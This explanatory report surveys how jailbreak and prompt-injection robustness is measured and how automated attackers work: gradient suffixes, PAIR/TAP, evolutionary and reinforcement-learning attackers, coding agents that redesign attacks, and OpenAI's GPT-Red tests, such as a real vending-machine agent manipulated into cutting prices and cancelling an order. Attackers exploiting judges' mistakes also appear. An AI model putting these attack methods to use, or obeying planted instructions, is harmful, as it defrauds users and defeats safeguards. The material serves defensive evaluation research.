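Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in a real model when they varied its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

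Comparisons between attacks are also unfair when one attack gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival, after sampling 392 answers to each request with its own method and only one with the rival's. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking by changing the number of attempts. An attack that repeatedly rewrote the request had a 64% success rate when it could collect up to 25 answers, compared with 32% for an attack that wrapped the request in science fiction and could collect only one. When each could collect up to five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate was 16% and the science fiction attack's was 66%. The change also removed four of the rewriting attack's five starting points, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

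Repeating a harmful request unchanged can be enough to get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to an older open model, Llama 2, 100 times each. Their stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave a figure of about 42%. Any more sophisticated attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same budget.

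The best way to report all this is a curve showing the share of scenarios broken as the number of attempts grows. Gray Swan's prompt-injection test gives three points on such a curve, at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. At 15 attempts, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports the reverse, the share of cases in which the model withstands all n attacks. Neither curve shows how the model would fare against an attacker with thousands of attempts.

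### Breadth and effort

Testers measure how close a technique comes to a universal jailbreak by counting how many requests in a fixed set it gets the model to answer. Success within k attempts does not show this, because the attacker may have used a different technique for each request.

Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five. Their final system had one such vulnerability, but no attack answered all eight, and they reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The attack they found would count as universal under a looser definition they also cite, which requires success on only a majority of the questions. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a simple procedure that makes the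 model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. Anyone who claims that a model has no known universal jailbreaks should state how many requests a jailbreak must work on and how detailed the answers must be.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how many high-risk vulnerabilities testers found per thousand queries. The rate fell from about 0.019 for the older system (13 in 695,000 queries) to 0.005 for the final system (one in 198,000). The improvement may be real, but one discovery is very little evidence. At the old rate, testers would have found three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

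The effort needed to find the first universal jailbreak is the measure closest to what developers say they want. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break the first on biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the second. The Institute's Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of inventing it. Results also vary by subject. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests.

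The measured effort also depends on whether testers count only the successful attacker's hours or everyone's. The one high-risk attack on Anthropic's final system took its finder 30 hours, while all participants together spent about 1,736 hours on that system. The testers' skill matters too. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that answered all eight questions on an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. When nobody succeeds, the hours spent are only a minimum estimate of how long those testers would need with those methods.

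If testers measure effort in dollars, they can add together the costs of labour, computing and replacement accounts. Clymer and colleagues suggest switching bans off during the main test but telling testers when they would have been banned, then adding the time a separate team needed to get a new account. The cost of finding a jailbreak is still a poor guide to what later users will spend, because they may get a working one free from a forum. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example therefore monitors black markets and buys jailbreaks whose price falls to what an amateur might pay.

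### False refusals

A model can get a perfect robustness score by refusing everything, so robustness scores need to be reported with a false-refusal rate. Refusing too much hurts people with legitimate requests, such as a nurse asking about an overdose or a programmer fixing a security flaw. Two safeguards are comparable only if they block similar amounts of legitimate use. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set most of their classifiers to block 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations before comparing them.

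The final system would have refused 0.05% of queries in real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the version Anthropic described in 2025. Both figures include justified refusals, so the rates of false refusal are lower. But most users never ask about pathogens or toxins, so an average over all traffic can hide a much higher rate among biologists. When the researchers tested it alone, one component of the final system, which reads the model's internal activity, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. A developer should also test legitimate requests from the fields that its safeguards cover. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.6.

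### Which measure suits which purpose

When the goal is to find flaws, the attack success rate hardly matters. The useful results are the number of distinct flaws, how serious each one is and how reliably someone else can reproduce it. A judge that flags too many outputs is acceptable here, because a person will check everything it flags and missing a flaw is worse than wasting an hour on a false alarm.

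When developers train a model on attacks, a held-out attacker's success rate per attempt shows whether the resistance carries over, and the rate of false refusals shows whether the model has merely become overcautious. The judge needs special care because its verdicts often guide the attacking program. Schwinn and colleagues warn that an attack optimised to satisfy a judge may exploit the judge's mistakes instead of producing harmful answers. Developers who train on such attacks would then be teaching the model to resist the wrong thing.

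To compare the robustness of two models, testers should plot attack success against the number of attempts for each, using the same requests, budgets and rate of false refusals. They should also check the judge's verdicts against human verdicts separately for each model. If they can report only one number, the success rate within a stated number of attempts is better than the average per attempt, unless each victim will face only one attempt.

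When a developer is deciding whether a model resists jailbreaks well enough to release, the most informative measure is the time or money needed to find a jailbreak that works on most of the relevant requests and produces answers good enough to help the attacker the developer has in mind. This measure is also the least precise, and skilled testers need many hours to produce it. Prompt injections need a different standard, because a single success can empty a bank account. For these, the developer needs to know how likely an attacker is to achieve each harmful action within a realistic number of attempts, and roughly how many users an attacker could reach.

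## How an automated attack improves itself

An automated attacker uses the judge's scores to decide what to try next. Without useful scores, it is mostly guessing.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants the input that scores highest, and has to find it before the attempt budget runs out. More formally, it looks for the input x that maximises

E[S(x, y)], where y is the target's response to x,

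using at most N queries. S is the judge's score. E stands for the average over all the responses the target might give, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. In a jailbreak, x is everything the user writes. In a prompt injection, x is only the material that a third party can plant, and the score usually depends on what the model then does.

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) use a version of this objective with scores from 0 to 100. They train a model to write the prompts, looking for the model settings that produce the highest average score.

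The attacker can't calculate the average directly because it sees only one response per query, so a promising input may score badly by chance. The average can also be the wrong goal. If one attacker scores 30 on each of ten attempts and another scores 100 once and 0 nine times, the first has the higher average, but only the second has found a working jailbreak.

### The loop that most methods share

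Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the best, and update whatever produces the next batch. In a harmless example with made-up scores, a garden centre has told its chatbot to discuss only plants, and a tester wants it to recommend a cheese. A judge scores a refusal 0 and a clear recommendation 10.

In the first round, the attacker proposes four questions. Three are about cheese or lunch and score 0. The fourth asks which herbs go with cheese and scores 3, because the reply mentions soft cheese in passing. The attacker selects that question and updates its approach so every new question starts from herbs. In the second round, the questions score 0, 2, 4 and 6. The attacker keeps the one that scored 6, and in the third round a variant leads the chatbot to recommend a goat's cheese to eat with thyme. That variant scores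 10, and the attack has taken 12 queries in total.

If the judge had reported only pass or fail, it would have marked all of the first eight queries as fails. Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker with only this feedback can do little more than search at random. In one of their attacks, a separate model therefore rated each attempt from 1 to 10, and the attacker also saw the target's responses.

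Partial scores can also lead the attacker to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, a judge that counted mentions of cheese would reward a reply that repeated the word fifty times. Similarly, when Nasr and colleagues attacked one defence, their attacker learned that repeating a phrase made the target more likely to echo it, which raised the score but revealed little about the defence.

The selection step has a drawback too, since it can discard useful attempts. The attacker dropped each question about lunch after one bad score, but one of them might have led to a quicker route. Attack methods differ in how they handle this, and even more in what information about the target they can use.

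### Gradient methods

A gradient method needs the target model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders have these only if the developer publishes or shares them. The best-known gradient method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request and changes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until the model complies. The finished suffix often looks like gibberish.

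GCG doesn't wait for a judge to read a full answer. It measures how likely the model is to start its answer with a chosen agreeable opening, t, and tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −log p(t | x),

where p(t | x) is the probability that the model writes t after reading x. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model which has begun by agreeing will probably carry on. The loss can fall while the model is still refusing, so even a failed attempt gives the attacker useful feedback.

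At each step, the gradient is used to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce the loss most at each position in the suffix. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a much larger change. GCG therefore picks a random batch of the promising swaps, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Considering every position at once worked much better than choosing one in advance, as a similar earlier method did. On the open model Vicuna, GCG produced the exact target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for the earlier method.

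GCG usually runs for 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, so it makes 256,000 queries to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. The attacker runs these queries on their own copy of the model, where nobody can ban the account, but a company would probably notice that many attempts on its public service.

Even with this budget, GCG can get stuck because the number of possible suffixes is enormous and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) measured its success at 56% on Vicuna but only 2% on Llama 2 in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. A low loss makes the desired opening likely, but the rest of the answer may still be useless. Nasr and colleagues considered gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work on ordinary text.

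An attacker who lacks a closed model's weights can build a suffix on open models and try it on the closed one. Zou and colleagues did this with up to 84% success on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. In a later test by Chao and colleagues, with different requests and a different judge, suffixes built on Vicuna worked on only 4% of requests to a newer GPT-4.

Some services don't share weights but do report the probability of each token they write. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) showed that these probabilities can be enough to guide an attack. The program randomly changes a few tokens of a suffix added to the prompt, and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. It tries up to 10,000 changes and can start over up to 10 times. The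 researchers combined the suffix with a prompt template they had written by hand. On the smallest Llama 2 model, the template alone never worked. Adding the random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. Claude did not report probabilities, so this search could not run on it directly, but the researchers jailbroke the Claude models in other ways.

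### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search works on whole passages of text and needs only the target's responses. It keeps a pool of past attempts, makes altered copies of some of them, scores the copies and adds the best to the pool. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model reads earlier attempts, their scores and the target's responses, then writes eight altered copies at a time.

The pool has to stay diverse, or every attempt in it will soon be a minor variation on the same idea. Nasr and colleagues therefore sorted attempts into a grid by length and by how much they differed from others, and kept only the best one in each cell. In the cheese example, a question about lunch could have survived in its own cell even though the herb questions scored higher.

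This attack had a budget of 800 queries for each scenario, compared with 256,000 for GCG. Where it worked, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the models and defences tested. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so continuing the same run added little. Results also varied a lot from run to run, and the researchers thought several separate searches would make better use of extra queries than one long one.

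### Attacker models that rewrite after a refusal

A language model can also read a refusal and try a different wording, as a person would. Chao and colleagues automated this in a method called PAIR. The attacker model receives the goal and some general advice on persuasion, and writes a prompt. The target answers, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt failed, the attacker is given the prompt, the response and the score, assesses what improved, and writes another prompt. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the target cannot detect the repeated attempts.

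PAIR usually runs 30 of these exchanges in parallel with up to three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. A successful attack on Vicuna took about 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents. PAIR broke Vicuna on 88% of requests and GPT-4 on 48%, but Llama 2 on only 4% and Claude 2 on none.

The exchange stops as soon as the judge reports a success, so a false alarm ends the search with a prompt that doesn't work. If the judge misses a success, the attacker abandons a working prompt. Chao and colleagues chose a judge that wrongly flagged only 7% of harmless answers, although it missed 47% of the jailbreaks in their sample.

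*Tree of Attacks* (2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP. The attacker writes several revisions of each promising prompt, so the attempts form a tree, and an evaluator model prunes the weak branches. The target receives at most b × w × d queries, where b is the number of revisions per prompt, w is the number of prompts kept each round and d is the number of rounds. PAIR is the special case with one revision and no pruning. In the paper's experiments, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries.

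These methods can stall because the attacker model never changes. Everything it learns about the target is in the text of the conversation, and a model that can't write effective prompts at the start may not learn to by reading its failed attempts. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed PAIR, TAP and repeated sampling 120 attempts each per request. Repeated sampling, which asked the attacker for fresh prompts without showing it earlier results, outperformed both in all 12 combinations of attacker and target. It succeeded on 55.9% of requests on average, while PAIR and TAP each averaged about 14%.

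That result casts doubt on the idea of learning from refusals, but it may depend on the attacker. Hu and colleagues used a small model with about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one could well learn more from the same feedback. Still, Chao and colleagues had already found that many short exchanges worked better than a few long ones, which suggests that much of PAIR's success came from trying many different openings.

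### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The attacker writes a group of prompts, the judge scores the target's responses, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that drew high-scoring responses. OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, this way. The method can work with access to only the target's responses, but the tester must be able to retrain the attacker.

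A common version compares each prompt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the prompt's score, m is the group's mean score and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A positive A makes a prompt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. The second round of cheese questions scored 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the mean was 3 and the values of A are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If all four had scored 0, there would have been no difference to learn from.

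Well-defended models refuse nearly everything an untrained attacker writes. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each case and updated the attacker across sessions. Against one defence, early attempts all scored badly. Midway through training, a few partly succeeded, and the attacker quickly refined them into a precise attack. A tester who had stopped just before those partial successes would have reported a strong defence.

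Burzyński and colleagues deal with the lack of early successes by starting with an easier target. They train an add-on that makes the target rarely refuse, then reduce its strength in steps until the original model is back. The target's weights at stage k are

W₀ + (k/K) × ΔW,

where W₀ is the original set of weights, ΔW is the change made by the add-on and K is the number of steps. Training starts at k = K, with the add-on at full strength, and moves to the next stage when a group of prompts averages at least 60 out of 100. The last stage, k = 0, uses the unmodified target.

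The researchers tested this "curriculum of models" on requests about chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, choosing requests that were hard but possible to get answered. They trained a separate attacker for each request. The curriculum had a higher average success rate than direct training in all 12 combinations of request and target, and direct training found nothing in 11 of them. Its average success per attempt still ranged from under 1% to 61%. The size of the steps also mattered, since with two steps instead of five, all three training runs reached the original model and then failed.

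An attacker trained on eight requests at once could also get answers to 39 requests it had not seen in training. In that setting, an existing method called PRBO had success rates of 60% and 63% on the two targets, compared with 44% and 54% for the curriculum. PRBO also learns from a more compliant version of the target, but adjusts each reward by how likely the original model was to give the same response. Direct training got 56% on the second target, perhaps because the easier requests in the mix prepared the attacker for the harder ones.

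The training runs cost only about $50 for one request and $200 for several, so access to the weights is a bigger obstacle than money. A developer can weaken its own model in this way, but an outside tester would need the developer to supply weakened versions. The attacker model may also refuse to write jailbreaks, as it still did at the end of many failed PRBO runs. Removing those refusals helped in only one run out of three. The AI Security Institute's automated attack on classifiers also progresses from easy to hard, but it makes the request easier instead of weakening the target.

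### Attackers that keep learning during the test

An attacker's training usually finishes before the test begins, but Hu and colleagues' method, Red-TTT, keeps updating the attacker while it works on each request. The attacker divides its 120 attempts into 15 rounds of eight and adjusts a small add-on to its weights after each round. It discards the add-on and starts again for the next request.

Because one working prompt is enough, Red-TTT gives most of the credit to the best attempt. It converts the scores into weights that grow exponentially with the score, then subtracts an equal share from each. For the cheese questions, which scored 0, 2, 4 and 6, one plausible setting gives the best question 87% of the weight. After 25% is subtracted from each, only that question becomes more likely. The question that scored 4 becomes slightly less likely, although ordinary training would have made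 it more likely. The formula spreads credit more evenly in early rounds, when it isn't yet clear which approach will work.

Average success rose from 55.9% to 72.4%, with the same number of attempts as repeated sampling. The method also succeeded on between 23% and 69% of the requests that repeated sampling had failed on, depending on the attacker and target. In one case, the unchanged attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to do as well, though Hu and colleagues don't claim this figure holds elsewhere.

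The gain depends heavily on the details of the method. When the researchers replaced the exponential weights with the ordinary group comparison, success in one setting fell from 66% to 50%, about the same as with no learning at all. Removing the store of earlier successes or changing the number of rounds had similar effects. Red-TTT used the same classifier to reward the attacker and to help decide the final result, but it still ranked first when a separate judge rescored some of the answers.

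### Agents that redesign the attack

In all these methods, people write the program that runs the attack, and the computer searches within it. In 2026, some researchers handed the program itself to a coding agent, a model that can edit and run software. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave an agent one file containing the whole attack strategy. The agent reads the latest results, guesses why some attempts failed, and edits the file. A separate program, which the agent may not change, then runs the new strategy for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the score goes up and reverts it otherwise.

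The attack success rate makes up 60% of that score. The rest rewards variety, new prompts, and success across more kinds of harm and more targets, so the agent doesn't just repeat one trick. Three judges from different companies vote on each answer.

One experiment varied how much of the attack program the agent could edit. Every version started with the same nine techniques and had 30 rounds against GPT-4.1. When the agent could change only numerical settings, success averaged 46% in the later rounds. Letting it add new prompt templates raised this to 64%, and letting it rewrite the whole program raised it to 79%. The agent limited to settings ran out of useful ones to adjust, and the one that could add templates found that each new template helped for only a round or two. With full access, the agent could combine techniques and choose different ones for different kinds of request.

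Two longer runs each produced a set of 200 prompts. Together they cost $116 and took about 15 hours of computing. The better set succeeded on 40% of attempts across five models not used to develop it, 17 percentage points more than the best existing collection. Its success rate ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini to 3% on GPT-5.2. Individual successes were also partly luck, since only about 29% of the prompts that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked again when resent.

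*Claudini* (2026) describes a similar experiment with gradient methods, which need the weights of the target or a substitute. Its agents could read more than 30 existing attack algorithms and their results, write new ones and test them with a fixed amount of computing power. One target was an open OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 unfamiliar harmful requests past it, compared with 48% for the best existing one. The older algorithms had fitted the single practice request almost perfectly but did worse on new requests. The agents developed another algorithm on unrelated models and meaningless strings of tokens. It succeeded in every test against a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best existing method succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning.

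Most of the progress in *Claudini* came from combining and tuning published ideas. When one agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. *Claudini* suggests that the set-up may partly explain this, because the agents had to run a complete attack to test even a small idea.

An attacker targeting an AI agent has to choose where to plant its instructions as well as what they should say. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) introduces DTap-Red, an attacker that can place text in emails, documents, tool descriptions and other material, or spread an attack over several of them. The judge checks what happened in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal, for instance whether money left an account. If the attack failed, a second judge looks for the reason. DTap-Red tries another location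 if the target never read the planted text, and changes the text if the target read it and refused. It also stores what has worked on similar goals.

Chen and colleagues used DTap-Red, with at most 10 rounds per goal, to build a set of attacks that worked on one agent. They then ran the same attacks on eight combinations of model and agent software, where the third-party attacks succeeded between 17.7% and 55.7% of the time. DTap-Red did not adapt the attacks to each of those targets, so attacks built for a specific target might well succeed more often.

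### The work that people still do

In 2025, skilled people could still find attacks that the programs missed. Nasr and colleagues compared contestants in their competition with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios. The contestants collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favoured the contestants, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best single contestant who tried all 29 still did slightly better than the search, breaking 75%.

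Part of the explanation is that the programs were improving attempts within an approach that people had chosen. Nasr and colleagues picked the method they thought most likely to break each defence. For each defence they attacked with reinforcement learning, they wrote a separate scoring rule and gave the attacker the section of the defence's paper that explained how it worked. A person who reads such a description may notice an assumption the defence depends on and attack it directly, while a program that only follows scores has to find the weakness by chance.

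Coding agents can now do some of this work. They read the results, suggest why an attack failed and change the method. This weakens Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Claudini* argues that researchers should treat an attack by such agents as the minimum test of any new defence. That seems reasonable, given that Gautam and colleagues' two long runs cost only $116 in total. But it would be a mistake to replace skilled testers with these agents, because the studies mainly compare them with other programs and the agents rely heavily on published ideas.

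People also still decide what the agents should aim for. Gautam and colleagues rewrote their judges' instructions because judges using the first version flagged answers that merely discussed a harmful topic. The share of flagged answers that really were harmful then rose from 66.5% to 91.3%. The *Claudini* researchers moved the agent to a new practice model when progress stopped, and could step in if the agent started gaming the score. For DTap, 17 specialists spent about 16,000 hours over 20 months building the platform and its collection of attacks. Their work included writing the harmful goals and the judges, and reviewing what DTap-Red produced.

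## What developers test before release

OpenAI's documents from 2026 show how one developer uses these methods. They cover three releases in under five months (GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November) and GPT-Red, the model that OpenAI trained to attack its own systems. Other developers may work differently. OpenAI also changed its tests between releases, so some tests have scores for one model but not for the next.

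### Tests that became too easy

To test GPT-5.2 for jailbreaks, OpenAI used requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that includes harmful requests and a grading method. The full set had become too easy, so OpenAI first removed the requests that every model, including the much older GPT-4o, had handled safely. One version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to an apparent weakness on illicit requests.

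Tests using known prompt injections also became less useful as models improved. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) hides instructions in material the model receives from connected services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, both scored 1.000. A harder set of attacks, aimed at search and software tools, stayed useful a little longer, with scores rising from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for Sol. OpenAI dropped both tests for Astra because recent models did too well on them.

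A test that every model passes doesn't help a developer identify which attack to worry about next. OpenAI was training attackers for this purpose by December 2024, when *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* applied reinforcement learning to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A year later, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to find attacks on its Atlas browser agent. GPT-Red came from the same line of work.

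### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI trains GPT-Red by self-play, in which GPT-Red attacks a varied set of defender models and both sides learn at the same time. They compete in a broad set of invented situations. Each situation specifies what counts as a successful attack and what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool.

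Suppose a user asks a defender to look up a museum's opening hours, and GPT-Red controls a banner on the museum's website, which it uses to try to get the defender to buy a ticket. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender buys one, and the defender earns a reward if it ignores the banner and reports the hours. Refusing to open the page would be a poor strategy, because OpenAI also rewards defenders for finishing the user's task. Training makes each side more likely to repeat what worked, so both face a slightly stronger opponent next time.

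When a model is well defended, few early attacks succeed, which holds back reinforcement learning. Self-play also helps with this problem because the defenders improve gradually. GPT-Red can learn from easy wins at first, then has to look for new attacks as the old ones stop working. Burzyński and colleagues got a similar effect by weakening the target and restoring it in steps. Practising against several defenders presumably also keeps GPT-Red from relying on weaknesses specific to one of them.

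OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which come after a model's initial training on text. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors had already supplied attacks for training each production model since GPT-5.3. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from its products because it deliberately trained the model to do harm.

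### Against people, a vending machine and a coding agent

To test GPT-Red on scenarios and goals that differed from those in its training, OpenAI rebuilt an existing prompt-injection contest and had both human red-teamers and GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human red-teamers found one in 13%.

This reverses the 2025 result, in which human contestants as a group broke every scenario that Nasr and colleagues gave them and an automated search broke 69%. The reversal may be partly due to the set-up, because the two studies used different scenarios, targets and attackers. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the number of attempts or the amount of time each side had, and a difference in either can easily change which side wins. GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker, but the target was an old model by then, so the 84% figure doesn't show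 how often GPT-Red would break the models that OpenAI was about to release.

The vending-machine trial is more realistic in some ways. An AI agent called Vendy, built by the company Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which actions the agent took in response to each attack. OpenAI then ran it against the real agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest allowed; got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too; and cancelled another customer's order.

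The attack carried over from a simulation to a live agent even though GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the underlying model and software. An outside criminal who built a copy to practise on would be in roughly the same position. The live test covered only one office vending machine, which is a small sample. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested in July.

OpenAI also tested what GPT-Red's special training had added, since a capable general model can write attacks when asked. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 with attack instructions each tried to steal data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used fewer tokens, so the training added ability beyond what GPT-5.5 showed with instructions alone. It is hard to tell how much it added from only ten scenarios and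 a small target model.

### What GPT-Red found in GPT-5.6

In July, OpenAI highlighted GPT-Red's 0.05% success rate with direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. In these attacks, the user is the attacker. The rate is an average over all attempts, in situations that OpenAI had kept out of training. GPT-Red had also helped to train the model, which is a serious limitation of the test.

For an agent that reads email and web pages, indirect attacks, which come from third parties, matter more than direct ones. OpenAI added results for indirect attacks to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, almost four weeks after publishing it. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol. The rates for the two cheaper models in the family, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. Sol's rate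 for indirect attacks was about 75 times its rate for direct attacks.

Sol had a perfect score on the older test with connected services, so that test did not reveal these failures. Luna also went from weakest of the three on the fixed search and tool attacks, with 0.897, to strongest against GPT-Red. The gaps are small and may be partly noise. A less capable model may also be worse at carrying out an attacker's instructions, which would make it look more secure than it is.

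OpenAI points out that GPT-Red controlled only one message in each final attack. A real attacker might plant instructions in both an email and its attached document. The test also used improved grading, because earlier versions of the direct scenarios were sometimes ambiguous and let the attacker fool the grader.

The training seems to have worked against particular weaknesses. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of direct injection that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI also checked general abilities and needless refusals and found no loss in Sol's normal capabilities, so Sol's robustness did not come merely from doing less.

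OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against jailbreaks using attackers that probe the model, adapt and escalate over a conversation, and found Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5. It called these results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. Six months of increasingly strong prompt-injection training had apparently done little to improve the model's own resistance to jailbreaks.

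Much of GPT-5.6's protection against jailbreaks came from the systems around the model. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It used the results to improve its safeguards and planned to keep searching after release. Its cyber safeguards for Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. OpenAI admitted that they would also hinder some legitimate users, who could retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

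### Fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra

The Astra card, from September 2026, separates tests that many reports combine. OpenAI gives results for fixed jailbreaks, adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injections, and then describes attacks on the model with its safeguards switched on.

The fixed test used prompts that attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote to break earlier GPT models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused with the production classifiers off. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper models related to Astra, later in September.

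| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the difference between GPT-5.6 and Astra as products. The prompts were written to beat the older models, and the test leaves out the classifiers that GPT-5.6 relied on. OpenAI says its work on GPT-5.6 greatly strengthened the system around the model, while for Astra it invested further in the model itself. A test of the model alone would show the work on Astra more clearly.

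Even so, Astra probably didn't improve just by memorising its training attacks. A held-out attacker wrote half the prompts in each test. OpenAI doesn't report results for that half separately, but the totals limit how badly Astra can have done on it. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology attacks. If all those failures came from the held-out half, Astra still refused 94.6% of that half. The same calculation for cyber gives at least 83%, so Astra could be noticeably worse there at refusing unfamiliar attackers than familiar ones.

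The cheaper models deserve as much attention as the flagship because an attacker can choose which one to use. High-risk biology attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol 14.2% of the time, about five times the rate for Astra. Sol is less capable than Astra, and OpenAI rates its cyber risk one level lower, but both models are in the same risk category for biology.

OpenAI separately estimated how often ordinary users would see harmful answers from GPT-5.6, which none of these percentages measure. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 write a new final reply for each, and graded the results automatically. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI used the method to reproduce known rates for GPT-5.5, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.2.

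### Scoring the worst of many attempts

OpenAI runs an adaptive, multi-turn test of Astra using held-out attackers, which it describes as quite different from the ones it trained Astra on. OpenAI scores the worst case, so Astra passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the n attempts.

A worst-case score is stricter than an average over attempts but more sensitive to grading mistakes. OpenAI noted of the GPT-5.6 version that a high score at a large budget requires the model to answer safely and the grader to judge correctly on every attempt. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, and its mistakes are independent, a flawless model would appear to fail about 22% of cases at 50 attempts. Evaluators should therefore check the apparent failures at the largest budgets before comparing models there.

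Astra did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI plots the results as curves without stating the values, so the size of the improvement is harder to see than its direction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for a general audience, calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no rates.

OpenAI also tests Astra with simulated users who aren't attackers. They talk to the model at length about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, adapting each message to the model's last reply. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow OpenAI's policies, and Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. But a high average can hide a dangerous reply, since a conversation with 19 safe replies and one dangerous one would score 95%. A worst-case score would be more appropriate for users at risk of suicide.

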